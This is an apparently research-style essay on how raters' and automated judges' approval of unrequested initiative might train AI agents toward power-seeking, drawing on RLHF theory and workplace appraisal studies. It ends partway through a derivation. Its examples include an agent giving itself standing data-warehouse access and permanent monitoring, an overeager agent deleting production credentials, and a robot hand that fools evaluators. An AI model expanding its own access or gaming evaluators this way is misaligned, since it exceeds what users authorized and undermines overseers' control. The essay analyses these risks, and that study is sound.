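# How evaluators' approval of visible initiative can reinforce power-seeking in trained AI agents

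## How a rater's approval shapes an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal set by a person. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends messages. Developers train agents in several stages. In some of these, the agent produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The evaluator can be a person (a rater), a second AI model instructed to grade the first (an automated judge), or a program that checks the result. The term also covers a supervisor who appraises an employee.

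An evaluator's approval is a proxy for what the person who set the task needs, and the two can differ when an agent shows initiative. Management research suggests that supervisors often give credit for visible activity, sometimes when it doesn't benefit the organization. If evaluators of AI agents do the same, training on their scores could give agents a tendency to gather access, resources and control. Whether it does is an empirical question with several parts, which a small example helps to separate.

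### The sales report

Suppose a company's nightly sales report starts failing because of a faulty database query, and an employee asks an agent to fix it. In Response A, the agent fixes the query and mentions that a second job has the same fault. In Response B, the agent fixes the query equally well, but it also rewrites the second job, gives itself standing access to the data warehouse (the company's central store of data), and sets up a permanent monitoring task under its own account. A rater reads both responses and must choose the better one.

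The rater might well choose B, and that would be reasonable because the second job did need fixing and monitoring catches failures. But B goes beyond the task in several different ways.

Visible initiative is unrequested activity that the evaluator can see, whether or not it helps. Both responses show it, since nobody asked about the second job. A request's authorized scope is the set of actions it permits, explicitly or by reasonable implication, and scope expansion is acting beyond that scope. Response A only points out the further work and leaves the decision to the employee, so it shows initiative without expanding scope. Rewriting the second job is scope expansion even if the rewrite is flawless.

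Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define this idea in *Overeager Coding Agents*. An operation is overeager if it falls outside the set of actions that the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorizes, and either changes the state of the system or reads from a list of sensitive places, such as stored keys and command histories. A is not overeager by this definition, even though the agent must have looked at the second job to spot the fault, because reading an ordinary file changes nothing. Their leading example is a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. A cautious agent deletes the two pieces of trash and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes an old file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Because both agents finish the tidying, Qu and colleagues treat overeagerness as a problem of authorization, not capability. *SNARE* (2026), which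 builds on their work, also describes an agent that completes the stated task but performs unauthorized actions along the way. An overeager action is therefore a scope expansion by an agent carrying out a harmless request, with no attacker involved, and B contains three such actions.

People will disagree about what counts as a "reasonable implication." Running the repaired report once to see whether it works is surely within the scope. It is less clear whether the scope includes a cleaner repair that changes code both jobs share.

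An expansion matters more when it gives the agent something it could use elsewhere. The rewritten second job doesn't, but standing access and a permanent task under its own account would be useful for almost anything the agent might do next. Instrumental expansion means gaining access, resources or influence that would be useful for many goals, beyond what the task needs. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information, self-enhancement and open options among the aims that they and others have proposed as useful to nearly every kind of agent. Instrumental expansion can still be within the authorized scope. If the employee had written "give yourself whatever access you like", the standing access would have been permitted but still more than the repair required.

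| What the agent does | Visible initiative | Scope expansion | Instrumental expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the query (A and B) | No | No | No |
| Mentions the second job (A) | Yes | No | No |
| Rewrites the second job (B) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes standing warehouse access (B) | Yes, if the evaluator can see it | Yes | Yes |
| Sets up permanent monitoring under its own account (B) | Yes, if the evaluator can see it | Yes | Yes |

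Power-seeking has no column because it is a general tendency across tasks and settings, not a property of a single action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goal, and adds that it does not require an AI to "want" power as a person might. One Response B is weak evidence of this tendency, since the agent may have reproduced a pattern common in the scripts of human engineers, who routinely set up monitoring.

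### From a comparison to a habit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for turning approval into behavior. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, which established this approach, and 31,000 for the final optimization.

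The preferences usually take the form of paired comparisons: a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The reward model's job is to predict these picks. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that produces a single number, the score r, for any prompt and output. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of contests, connects scores to picks:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

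The predicted probability that a rater will prefer one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each output an even chance, and if raters choose B over A in 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. During fitting, each comparison adds a loss of −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected output well above the chosen one. The algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Once fitted, the reward model can score outputs that no rater has seen, which is its purpose. This is also how a rater's verdict on a sales report can affect an agent's behavior on another task.

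In the reinforcement-learning step the language model generates fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty or a similar restraint, models can drift into writing nonsense that scores well, although Lambert notes that many developers have dropped the penalty in long training runs where a program checks the answers. How much the pressure to score well can magnify a small rating bonus is a question for formal models.

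In best-of-N selection, the system samples N outputs, scores them with the same reward model and gives the employee the highest-scoring one. Even if that output resembles Response B, selecting it does not change the underlying model or make similar outputs more likely in the future. They become more likely only if developers then train the model on the selected outputs, a procedure called rejection sampling.

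### Which output won, and not why

A comparison records only which response the rater preferred. Raters may have preferred B because the second job now works, because they like monitoring, or because B's message was longer, and the label is the same in every case. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that tended to use a particular word in its better answers but not in its worse ones. Evaluators picked the better answers for their quality, but the labels didn't separate the quality from the word, so the reward model came to give higher scores for the word itself. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection then both favored the word, even though the evaluators had no preference for it.

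The sales report has the same ambiguity. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap of 0.85 is the sum of separate scores for each element. It could be +1.2 for the rewritten job and −0.35 for the access and monitoring, in which case raters disliked the instrumental expansion but put up with it. It could also be +0.3 for the rewrite and +0.55 for the access and monitoring. These figures are invented, but both splits fit the comparisons exactly. On a later task that offers access but no second job to fix, a reward model that learned the first split would discourage the agent from taking the access, and one that learned the second would encourage it. Comparing A with a copy of A that adds only the standing access would show which split is right, whereas more comparisons of A with B would not.

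Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, and that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. In one of their examples, evaluators always recognize one sort of action as worth 1. They recognize another sort as worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, and overlook it and score it 0 in the rest. The second sort has the higher average score, 4 against 1, but loses six comparisons in ten. Paired comparisons therefore favor modest value that evaluators always notice over larger value that they often miss. A careful repair to a query could lose to an impressive list of extras for the same reason, because its benefit is the errors it prevents, which evaluators may not notice.

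Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand that developers trained on people's judgments of flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the two actions looked alike on screen. This case doesn't involve initiative, but the algorithm strengthened what evaluators could see in the same way.

### Where the score comes from now

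Human raters supply a shrinking share of these scores. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI judgment at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier than AI data but less biased. That difference could matter a good deal here, because human raters' differing views of unrequested work will partly cancel out, whereas an automated judge biased towards it will skew label after label in the same direction. Lambert does not expect AI feedback to replace human data altogether.

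Agent training has moved further from human raters than other kinds of AI training. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, observe that the great majority of agent benchmarks aim for automated grading, which lets the grade also serve as a training reward. If a task has a checkable outcome, a program can grade it, for example by running tests. If not, an automated judge often uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria in plain language. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained graded outputs itself, guided by rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. Many developers combine the methods. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards based on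 valid tool calls, the final state of a database or environment, and a judge's opinion on whether that state meets the user's intent.

Scoring a checkable outcome leaves much less room to credit initiative. If the test is whether last night's sales figures appear in the report, A and B both pass with equal scores, so training favors neither, but it also doesn't discourage what B did. Qu and colleagues likewise note that an agent can pass a capability test in full while destroying production credentials. This kind of scoring can even reward expansion if extra access makes the agent more likely to pass.

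An automated judge's score depends heavily on what the judge can inspect. Dücker and colleagues compare several designs. AutoRubric reads the complete record of the agent's tool calls but cannot open the files the agent produced. Archipelago compares the file system before and after the task and reads the changed documents. AutoRubric would see B's grant of access, but Archipelago would probably miss it, since a permission in a data warehouse is not a file in the agent's workspace. A judge that sees the grant will count it for or against the agent only if the rubric, or the judge's own reading of "helpful", gives it some weight.

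### Four links

The hypothesis that approval of initiative breeds power-seeking is a chain of four claims:

1. Evaluators credit visible initiative. Other things equal, they score an output higher when it contains unrequested activity that they can see.
2. The credit extends to expansion that the task did not need, such as the standing access in Response B.
3. Training strengthens what evaluators credited, so that the agent expands more often afterwards than before.
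4. The strengthened habit generalizes into power-seeking, and appears in tasks and settings unlike those of the training.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Evaluators may dislike unrequested work and rate it lower. They may also approve of A's remark about the second job but object to B's new permissions, rewarding initiative without rewarding expansion. Testing for this requires comparing cases where the useful work is the same and only the access differs. Even if evaluators do prefer expansion, training may not reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the agent produces, so it cannot reinforce expansion in an agent that never tries anything like B. A drift penalty or a competing reward may also outweigh a slight bonus. Ratings alone cannot show whether training has an effect, so researchers would need to train a model and measure its behavior before and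 after.

Generalization is the largest inference in this argument. An agent might learn to add monitoring tasks to data pipelines but do nothing comparable when it books travel or drafts contracts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a similar inference in the philosophical debate, from the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals to the claim that they will pursue it. The argument here starts from a trained habit of expansion rather than the usefulness of power, but it also needs separate evidence, from tests on tasks very different from those in training.

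The chain is therefore less likely than any single link. If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24 percent chance. If the last link alone failed, the agent would take unneeded access only when repairing data pipelines, but it would still be a hazard to companies that use it for those repairs.

Power-seeking can also arise without an evaluator's approval. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek and scored points only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to seize movable blocks and lock them in place because controlling the blocks helped them win. An agent that gathers access in deployment may likewise have learned to do so because it led to success at its tasks, and the behavior alone does not show whether task success or approval was the cause. To attribute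 the behavior to approval, researchers would have to compare agents whose training differed only in the feedback.

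## What workplace appraisals reward

The first two links in the chain are the claims that evaluators credit visible initiative and that they also credit expansion the task did not need. Management researchers have studied both among human employees for decades, usually by comparing supervisors' ratings of their staff with what the staff do.

Most of this work cannot distinguish rewards for visible initiative from rewards for useful results. Suppose an employee reorganizes a stockroom without asking, and her supervisor gives her a high rating. The supervisor may have rewarded the show of energy, or may have correctly noticed that people now find things faster, and the rating would be the same in both cases. To show that an appraisal rewarded something useless or harmful, researchers need a measure of what the organization gained that is independent of the supervisor's opinion, such as sales,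 equipment failures or a share price. Few studies of ordinary employees have such a measure, though studies of chief executives more often do.

### Ratings of initiative, and results

Researchers call unrequested effort at work "proactivity" and measure it with several overlapping questionnaires. Some cover "voice", which means speaking up with ideas or concerns, like the remark about the second job in Response A. Others cover "taking charge", which means changing working methods on one's own initiative and is closer to rewriting that job.

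*Construct Clean-Up in Proactivity Research* (2013), a meta-analysis of 163 samples with 36,079 people, reports correlations between proactivity and job performance of 0.13 to 0.34. The correlation depends on which questionnaire was used and how objectively performance was measured. Even a correlation of 0.34 leaves about 88 percent of the variation in performance unexplained. Still, the questionnaires about proactive behavior predicted performance well beyond what personality measures could.

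*Employee proactivity in organizations* (Thomas, Whitman and Viswesvaran, 2010) pooled 103 samples and found that voice had a corrected correlation of 0.59 with subjective ratings of performance but only 0.09 with objective measures, which was too small to distinguish from zero. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to this contrast.

Speaking up correlates more strongly with supervisors' ratings of performance than with objective measures, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks that supervisors reward talk. Very few studies had objective measures, so the two correlations come from largely different workplaces. When one supervisor rates both how often an employee speaks up and how well she performs, a general liking for her will raise both ratings and inflate the correlation. Objective measures also tend to be narrow. If a clerk's suggestion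 saves time for the whole office, her own output hardly changes, but her supervisor is right to give her credit for the idea.

Burris and colleagues then examined whether speaking up improves a person's own results. They asked 227 people who sold insurance by telephone for a large American company how often they took ideas to their manager and to their colleagues. The company gave each seller a performance score from 100 to 400, based on measures such as the share of calls that ended in a sale, whether customers kept their policies, and how satisfied they were. The researchers used the scores for the three months after the survey and adjusted for each seller's earlier score. For each extra point on a five-point scale of speaking up to the manager, performance was about 7 points higher, or a sixth of a standard deviation. Speaking up to colleagues was associated with slightly lower performance.

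The gain from speaking up was clear only under managers whom other managers considered competent. This fits the researchers' argument that a suggestion helps when its recipient can act on it. The data are correlational, and sellers with good prospects may simply talk to their managers more. But if the result holds, some initiative deserves the credit it gets. The study could not show whether supervisors give it too much credit, because the score did not include their opinions.

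### What supervisors infer from an unrequested act

Park, Tangirala and colleagues (2022) argue in *How and when managers reward employees' voice* that managers reward employees for speaking up because they take it as a sign of a proactive character, meaning that the person looks ahead and tends to seek change. They tested this in a preregistered experiment, in which 592 working adults in the United States responded to realistic written scenarios, and in a survey of 385 employees and their managers at the Indian branch of a technology company serving the oil and gas industry. When a manager had explicitly asked for ideas, speaking up was a weaker sign of a proactive character, and the reward that depended on that impression was smaller.

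That result is directly relevant to the first link because employees received part of the credit for offering ideas unasked. An employee who volunteers an idea appears to have initiative, whereas offering the same idea on request appears cooperative. Both studies measured the reward, though, not the value of the suggestions, so the managers may have been right to treat volunteering as a sign of a good employee.

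Employees' apparent motives matter too. Grant, Parker and Collins (2009), in *Getting credit for proactive behavior*, start from attribution theory, which deals with how people explain one another's conduct. When an employee takes something on unasked, a supervisor will wonder why. The supervisor is likely to see a wish to help if the employee usually shows concern for others, but may see a complaint or a bid for attention if the employee is often anxious or irritable.

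Grant and colleagues studied how supervisors appraise initiative, using samples of 103 managers and 55 firefighters. They measured initiative as speaking up, taking charge, getting senior people to attend to a problem, and helping before being asked. Initiative improved the overall appraisal more when employees expressed strong concern for others or little negative emotion. Employees who lacked that concern or showed much negative emotion got no better appraisal for helping before being asked. Fifty-five firefighters is a small sample for testing how two influences combine, though the pattern also held among the managers. Because supervisors supplied the performance scores, the study cannot show whether the projects of employees who expressed little negative emotion were any better.

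The supervisor's own outlook also affects the appraisal. Fuller, Marler and colleagues (2015), in *Leader reactions to follower proactive behavior*, propose that leaders who feel responsible for bringing about constructive change give more credit for initiative. *Bridge building within the province of proactivity* similarly argues that supervisors with proactive personalities are more likely to value and reward proactive subordinates. If so, two evaluators who watch the same employee could reasonably disagree about her even if both judged the results correctly.

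*Does your boss find you proactive…or pushy?* (Blickle and Wihler, 2014) summarizes three studies in which initiative benefited employees only when combined with social skill. In one, 143 employees reported how well they exploit opportunities for change, and their supervisors appraised their performance. Initiative was associated with better appraisals among employees who reported being good at this. In another, with 219 employees as well as their supervisors and colleagues, good appraisals required an employer that welcomed initiative and an employee who showed plenty of it, with enough social skill and sense of timing to use it well. Blickle and Wihler warn that people who rely on initiative alone soon look like troublemakers.

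Social skill could raise a supervisor's appraisal of an employee in two ways. A perceptive employee may choose better projects and better times for them, so the organization gains more. She may also just present the same project more attractively, which would be influence activity, meaning effort spent on improving the evaluator's opinion instead of the work.

An employee's reputation also affects how leaders judge initiative. Two Taiwanese studies in *Employee proactive behaviors and LMX from a reverse-lens perspective* found that initiative improved employees' relationships with their leaders because the leaders saw it as constructive, and that the effect was stronger for employees who had performed well in the past. Research described by Vlerick Business School began with a similar prediction, that managers would see strong performers who often ask for feedback as trying to improve, and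 average performers who do so as managing their image.

### Initiative that supervisors punish

Supervisors rate initiative much less favorably when it challenges them. A 2012 article by Burris, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, distinguished challenging voice, which seeks to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. In a survey of 281 restaurants, managers rated employees who voiced support more favorably and more often rated challengers as poor performers. Burris then had 45 business students and working professionals play the manager and read about one kind of employee or the other. Those who read about a challenger judged the employee less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less inclined to adopt the employee's idea. Leaders of four-person student teams reacted similarly to teammates who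 challenged them.

Warnings also fare worse than proposals. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that suggesting improvements is associated with higher job performance, and objecting to risks or current practices with lower. Some of this may be fair, since people in badly run units have more to object to and less chance to perform well. A good relationship with the boss does not seem to solve the problem. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that leaders were no more receptive to challenging messages from employees with whom they felt they had a strong relationship, although the researchers had expected them to be.

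The penalty for speaking up can extend to pay and promotion. *What do proactive people do?* (2001) followed 180 employees and their supervisors over two years. Innovation, career initiative and knowledge of office politics were associated with faster salary growth and more promotions, while speaking up was associated with slower progress. Salary and promotions are firmer evidence than a rating on a form, but the organization's evaluators still decide them, so they do not measure what the organization gained.

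Supervisors are sometimes right to object to initiative, since part of an appraisal's purpose is to mark down initiative that is badly judged. In interviews for *Contextualizing leaders’ interpretations of proactive followership* (2016), leaders of high-performing teams did not always welcome "overly eager followers". The same article cites a study by Chan (2006) in which initiative led to worse appraisals for employees who judged situations poorly.

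The contrary evidence therefore mainly limits when the first link holds. Supervisors react badly to initiative that contradicts them or comes from someone whose judgment they distrust. They respond better to initiative that adds something without implying criticism. In the sales-report example, an employee who builds an extra dashboard might well be received more warmly than one who warns that the report has been misleading people for a year, though the warning could be far more useful.

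### Rescue and prevention

Useful work can also go uncredited because its results aren't visible. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Nelson Repenning and John Sterman ask why companies so often abandon improvement programs that work. They draw on case studies in manufacturing and product development, and on a model of how people divide their time. Time spent on production raises output immediately, while time spent on maintenance, training or better processes raises the whole system's capability only after a delay, and that capability decays when people neglect it.

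When a manager who is short of output tells staff to produce more, they do so by cutting maintenance. Output rises for a while, because machines rarely fail right after a skipped inspection, but later drops below its starting point.

The delay also misleads the manager about his staff. Output went up when he applied pressure, so he concludes that they had been slacking. When the machines later break down, he blames a lack of effort again and applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman connect this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by people's character when their circumstances are the real cause. In such a company, an engineer who works through the night to restart a failed line becomes a hero, while a colleague whose maintenance kept another line running has no visible event to show for her work.

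One case is the chemical company DuPont, which spent more on maintenance than the best firms in its industry, yet its equipment ran less of the time because so much of the money went on repairs after breakdowns. This is good evidence of harm to the organization, since uptime and maintenance costs do not depend on a supervisor's impressions. The evidence on appraisal is weaker because it comes from interviews and cases, with no ratings to compare people who fix problems with people who prevent them.

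A rescue is also often somebody's assigned job. Employees get credit for the visible effort, whether or not anyone requested it, but may get none for preventive work they take on unasked. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model formalizes a related problem, in which rewards for measurable work draw effort away from unmeasured work.

### Pay, size and talent

Resources and scope are easier to measure than initiative, and a department's budget and headcount can be compared with its manager's pay. Some employers deliberately tie managers' pay to the resources they control. The Hay method, a widely used system for assigning jobs to pay grades, scores a job partly by the sum of money it affects. A manager whose budget grows can therefore move up a grade without doing the work any better.

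In *How Much Does Performance Matter?*, Tosi, Werner and colleagues (2000) pooled the research on chief executives' pay and found that firm size accounts for more than 40 percent of the variation in total pay, while firm performance accounts for less than 5 percent. These figures compare chief executives of large and small firms, so they do not show whether a chief executive gains from empire building, the enlargement of staff, budget or firm size beyond what serves the organization. When Tosi and colleagues looked at changes, growth in size explained only about 5 percent of the variation, and changes in financial performance explained a similar amount. On this evidence, a chief executive who enlarges a firm does not gain much more than one who improves its results.

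There is also an innocent explanation for the gap between large and small firms. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), assume that a better chief executive raises a firm's value by a certain percentage. A percentage of a large firm is worth more than the same percentage of a small one, so large firms outbid small ones for the scarcest talent. With the values they consider realistic, their model gives

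pay ∝ (size of the firm)^(1/3) × (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3)

In one model of executive pay, a firm worth eight times as much as another would pay its chief executive twice as much. The differences in talent can be tiny. Replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a firm's value by an estimated 0.016 percent, which is $16 million for a company worth $100 billion. On this account, boards reward talent, and the talented people happen to run large firms.

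### Acquisitions that lose money

An executive's talent is easier to distinguish from the firm's expansion when the firm grows in a way that harms its owners. A bad merger makes the company larger without making the executive more able. The board that sets the executive's pay does not control the share price, which measures whether the owners benefited.

Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, studied acquisitions by American companies between 1993 and 2000. In three quarters of the mergers that left the acquirer's shareholders worse off, the acquirer's chief executive came out better off. According to a University of Washington statement, *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance* (2007), a bad merger lowers the value of the shares and options the chief executive already holds, but new option grants after the deal typically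 make up the loss. After the merger, the chief executive's wealth still rose with good stock performance but had become insensitive to bad performance. A good deal remained more lucrative than a bad one, but the chief executive no longer bore most of the financial loss from a bad one.

The result depended on both the evaluator and the kind of growth. Harford and Li found that firms with stronger boards kept their chief executives' pay sensitive to poor performance after the merger. *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance* reports that chief executives received no such reward for major capital expenditures, although a new factory also makes a company larger. One possible reason is that an acquisition is a public event that prompts the board to revisit the pay contract, while a factory goes through the ordinary budget. If so, boards were rewarding the visible deal more than size itself,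 but the data do not settle this.

Other research supports this. According to *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes* (2021), earlier studies generally found that chief executives benefit from acquisitions on average and that these benefits are not correlated with the quality of the deal. One of those studies, Grinstein and Hribar (2004), found that bonuses for completing acquisitions between 1993 and 1999 were larger for more powerful chief executives and were unrelated to the deal's performance. *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay* (2005), by Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein, examined company growth in general. After controlling for past stock returns, it found that chief executives in the top quarter for expansion by issuing shares later earned about a third more than those in the bottom quarter.

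Defenders of the talent account can reply that running the merged company is a bigger job, and bigger jobs pay more on the market whatever the merger cost. A fall in the share price is also an imperfect measure of harm, because the firm might have done even worse without the deal. These points could justify a raise after a disappointing merger, but they do much less to explain why the bonus should rise with the chief executive's power. *Assessing Managerial Power Theory*, a meta-analysis of 219 American studies, likewise found that chief executives earn significantly more in most situations where researchers would expect them to have power over their own pay, and less where the board has more power.

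Publicity seems to make a difference too. American companies must now disclose the ratio of their chief executive's pay to that of their median worker. The European Corporate Governance Institute paper *Incentive Rebalancing and M&A Decisions After Pay Ratio Reporting* reports that after the rule took effect, chief executives at firms with high ratios saw 60 percent less pay growth from expanding their companies. If the earlier raises had been no more than the going rate for talent, firms should have found it hard to cut them so far. But embarrassed boards may have begun to pay less than the going rate.

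### Free cash flow and the budget-maximizing bureaucrat

Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) gives the best-known explanation of why managers expand firms at the owners' expense. Free cash flow is the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. If a firm takes in $100 million and has $60 million of such projects, the other $40 million is free cash flow, and shareholders would be better off receiving it. Managers would rather keep it to expand the firm, because growth increases the resources they control and often their pay.

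Jensen noted that middle managers also have an incentive to expand the firm, because firms tend to reward them with promotions and growth creates the new positions those promotions require. His remedy was debt, since a firm that must pay interest cannot spend the same money on expansion.

Several tests support him. Larry Lang, René Stulz and Ralph Walkling (1991) studied takeover bids and found that the bidder's shareholders did worse when the bidder had plenty of cash and few good investment opportunities. Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1994) examined 11 firms that received a windfall from a lawsuit. The windfall didn't improve the firms' investment opportunities, but managers mostly kept the cash inside the firm and often spent it on ventures that failed.

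Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found something different in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), a study of American state laws that protected managers from hostile takeovers. Protected managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while wages rose and productivity fell. If managers were empire builders, they would have built more once protected. The typical manager in these data wanted to avoid trouble more than to expand. Both findings are compatible with self-interest, but they differ on whether self-interested managers usually pursue growth.

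In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argued that public officials will try to maximize their agency's budget because their salary, reputation, power and patronage all tend to rise with it. In his model, the agency bargains with a single sponsor, such as a legislature, which knows what the service is worth to it but not the least it could cost. The agency offers a set amount of service for a set budget, and the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer.

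Let Q be the quantity of service, aQ − bQ² its total value to the sponsor, and cQ + dQ² its lowest possible cost. The sponsor's best quantity is the one at which an extra unit is worth exactly what it costs:

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The agency keeps going until the total value only just covers the total cost:

Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

If Q units are worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor and cost 20Q + Q², the best quantity is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 800. The agency supplies twice as many, and those 40 units are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. The sponsor buys all 40 together, so the loss on the second 20 cancels the gain on the first 20. The agency's output is double the best quantity as long as the sponsor still places some value on an extra unit at that point. A rater who must accept or reject Response B as a whole is in a similar position, because accepting the useful rewrite can also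 mean accepting the unneeded access.

Later research has given little support to Niskanen's assumption about careers. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found that the growth of an American federal agency made little difference to its employees' salaries, which the civil service largely protects from such influences. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that officials commonly ask for bigger budgets, but gave much less support to the idea that bigger budgets make them richer. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), argued that senior officials gain little from money that passes through their agency to others, and that they prefer small, prestigious units close to political power. Niskanen later accepted that officials care less about the total budget than about the part they can spend as they like.

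### How far the two links hold among employees

The first link has fair support as a statement about averages. Supervisors give credit for initiative, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that they give some of it because the initiative was unrequested. The evidence that the credit exceeds the benefit is much weaker. The best of it is the gap between 0.59 and 0.09, and the smaller figure rests on a handful of studies with narrow measures. Supervisors also penalize initiative from employees who challenge them or have a reputation for poor judgment, often enough that "evaluators reward initiative" is too simple a rule.

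The strongest evidence for the second link comes from chief executives, who are an unusual group. Boards rewarded them for acquisitions that lost shareholders money, and share prices provide the independent measure that other appraisal research lacks. But chief executives have some power over their boards, and Grinstein and Hribar found that bonuses were larger where that power was greater. To the extent that this power explains the bonuses, we can learn little from this evidence about what evaluators approve of when the person or system they judge has no power over them. Junior employees have no such power, and for now neither do AI agents in training.

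The second link is close to untested for ordinary employees, because studies of voice and taking charge do not separate an employee who does a useful extra job from one who does the same job and also acquires authority or resources she does not need. Existing results could support either of two predictions. A supervisor might see the second employee as more ambitious and capable, or might feel threatened, as participants in Burris's experiments did when an employee challenged accepted practice.

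## Formal models of visible effort, approval and power

Formal models assume that evaluators have certain preferences and derive how a person or a trained system would respond. They can show how much a slight preference would matter, but not whether evaluators have it. They also provide most of the theoretical arguments for the last two links in the chain, that evaluators' credit produces trained habits and that those habits lead to power-seeking.

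### Rewarding one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard economic treatment of visible and invisible work. In its model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Economists had mostly explained weak incentives as a way to shield employees from risk. Holmström and Milgrom argued that employers also have reason to keep incentives weak because rewarding one task changes how much effort employees put into the others.

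A small case shows how. An engineer spends v hours a week building dashboards, which her manager sees, and h hours checking data for errors, which he does not. She takes pride in both and values each hour at 6 before she counts the fatigue. The manager adds a reward of s for every hour on dashboards, so her payoff is

(6 + s)v + 6h − ½v² − ½h² − ½vh

The squared terms mean that each additional hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The final term means that hours on one task make hours on the other more tiring. She does best when v + ½h = 6 + s and h + ½v = 6. Let an hour of dashboards be worth 1 to the company and an hour of checking be worth 3.

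| Reward per dashboard hour | Dashboard hours | Checking hours | Total hours | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

With the strongest reward, she works 50% longer and the company gets 25% less, even before it pays her. The loss comes from the final term of the payoff. Without that term, she would check data for 6 hours regardless of the reward, and the extra dashboards would be a pure gain. In this model, the reward therefore does harm only when tasks compete for the same effort.

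Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task cannot be measured, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for the measurable task. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people. Both solutions depend on the employee doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward, as the engineer does out of pride.

An AI agent's time and tool calls are limited, even though it does not get tired, so any it spends on a monitoring task are unavailable for testing the repair. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave a score out of training when it reflects only the visible part of the work.

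### Effort spent on the evaluator

Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) deals with effort that may produce nothing except a better opinion of the employee. A manager choosing whom to promote needs information from the candidates, so she has to listen to them. The candidates then spend working time making their case to her. The company loses that time even if she makes the right choice.

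Employees are more tempted to lobby a manager when the manager has more discretion and they have more to gain. An employer can reduce this temptation by narrowing the pay gap between jobs or by replacing the manager's judgment with a rule. For example, an airline that lets flight attendants choose routes in order of seniority gives them no reason to lobby for the good ones. The drawback of such rules is that a manager who stops listening to self-serving arguments also misses the useful information in them.

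Influence activity can persist even when it fools nobody. If every candidate submits a glowing account of her own work, the manager can discount them all, but a candidate who submits a plain account will then look worse than she is. A reward model is less flexible than the manager because its scoring rule stays fixed until developers collect new comparisons and refit it. A discount that was right for the agent's early self-descriptions may therefore be too small for its later ones.

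An AI agent can learn to emphasize its own thoroughness without intending to impress anyone. If evaluators comparing responses more often choose the ones with this emphasis, training makes such responses more common.

### What training does to a small bonus

How much more common the behavior becomes depends on the drift penalty. Training changes the probabilities of the agent's outputs, rather than offering the agent a reward that it can accept or refuse, as an employer would. The objective described earlier, average score minus β times the divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution.

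*EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting language models to individual users, gives the derivation in a few lines. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of producing output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the score. Training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

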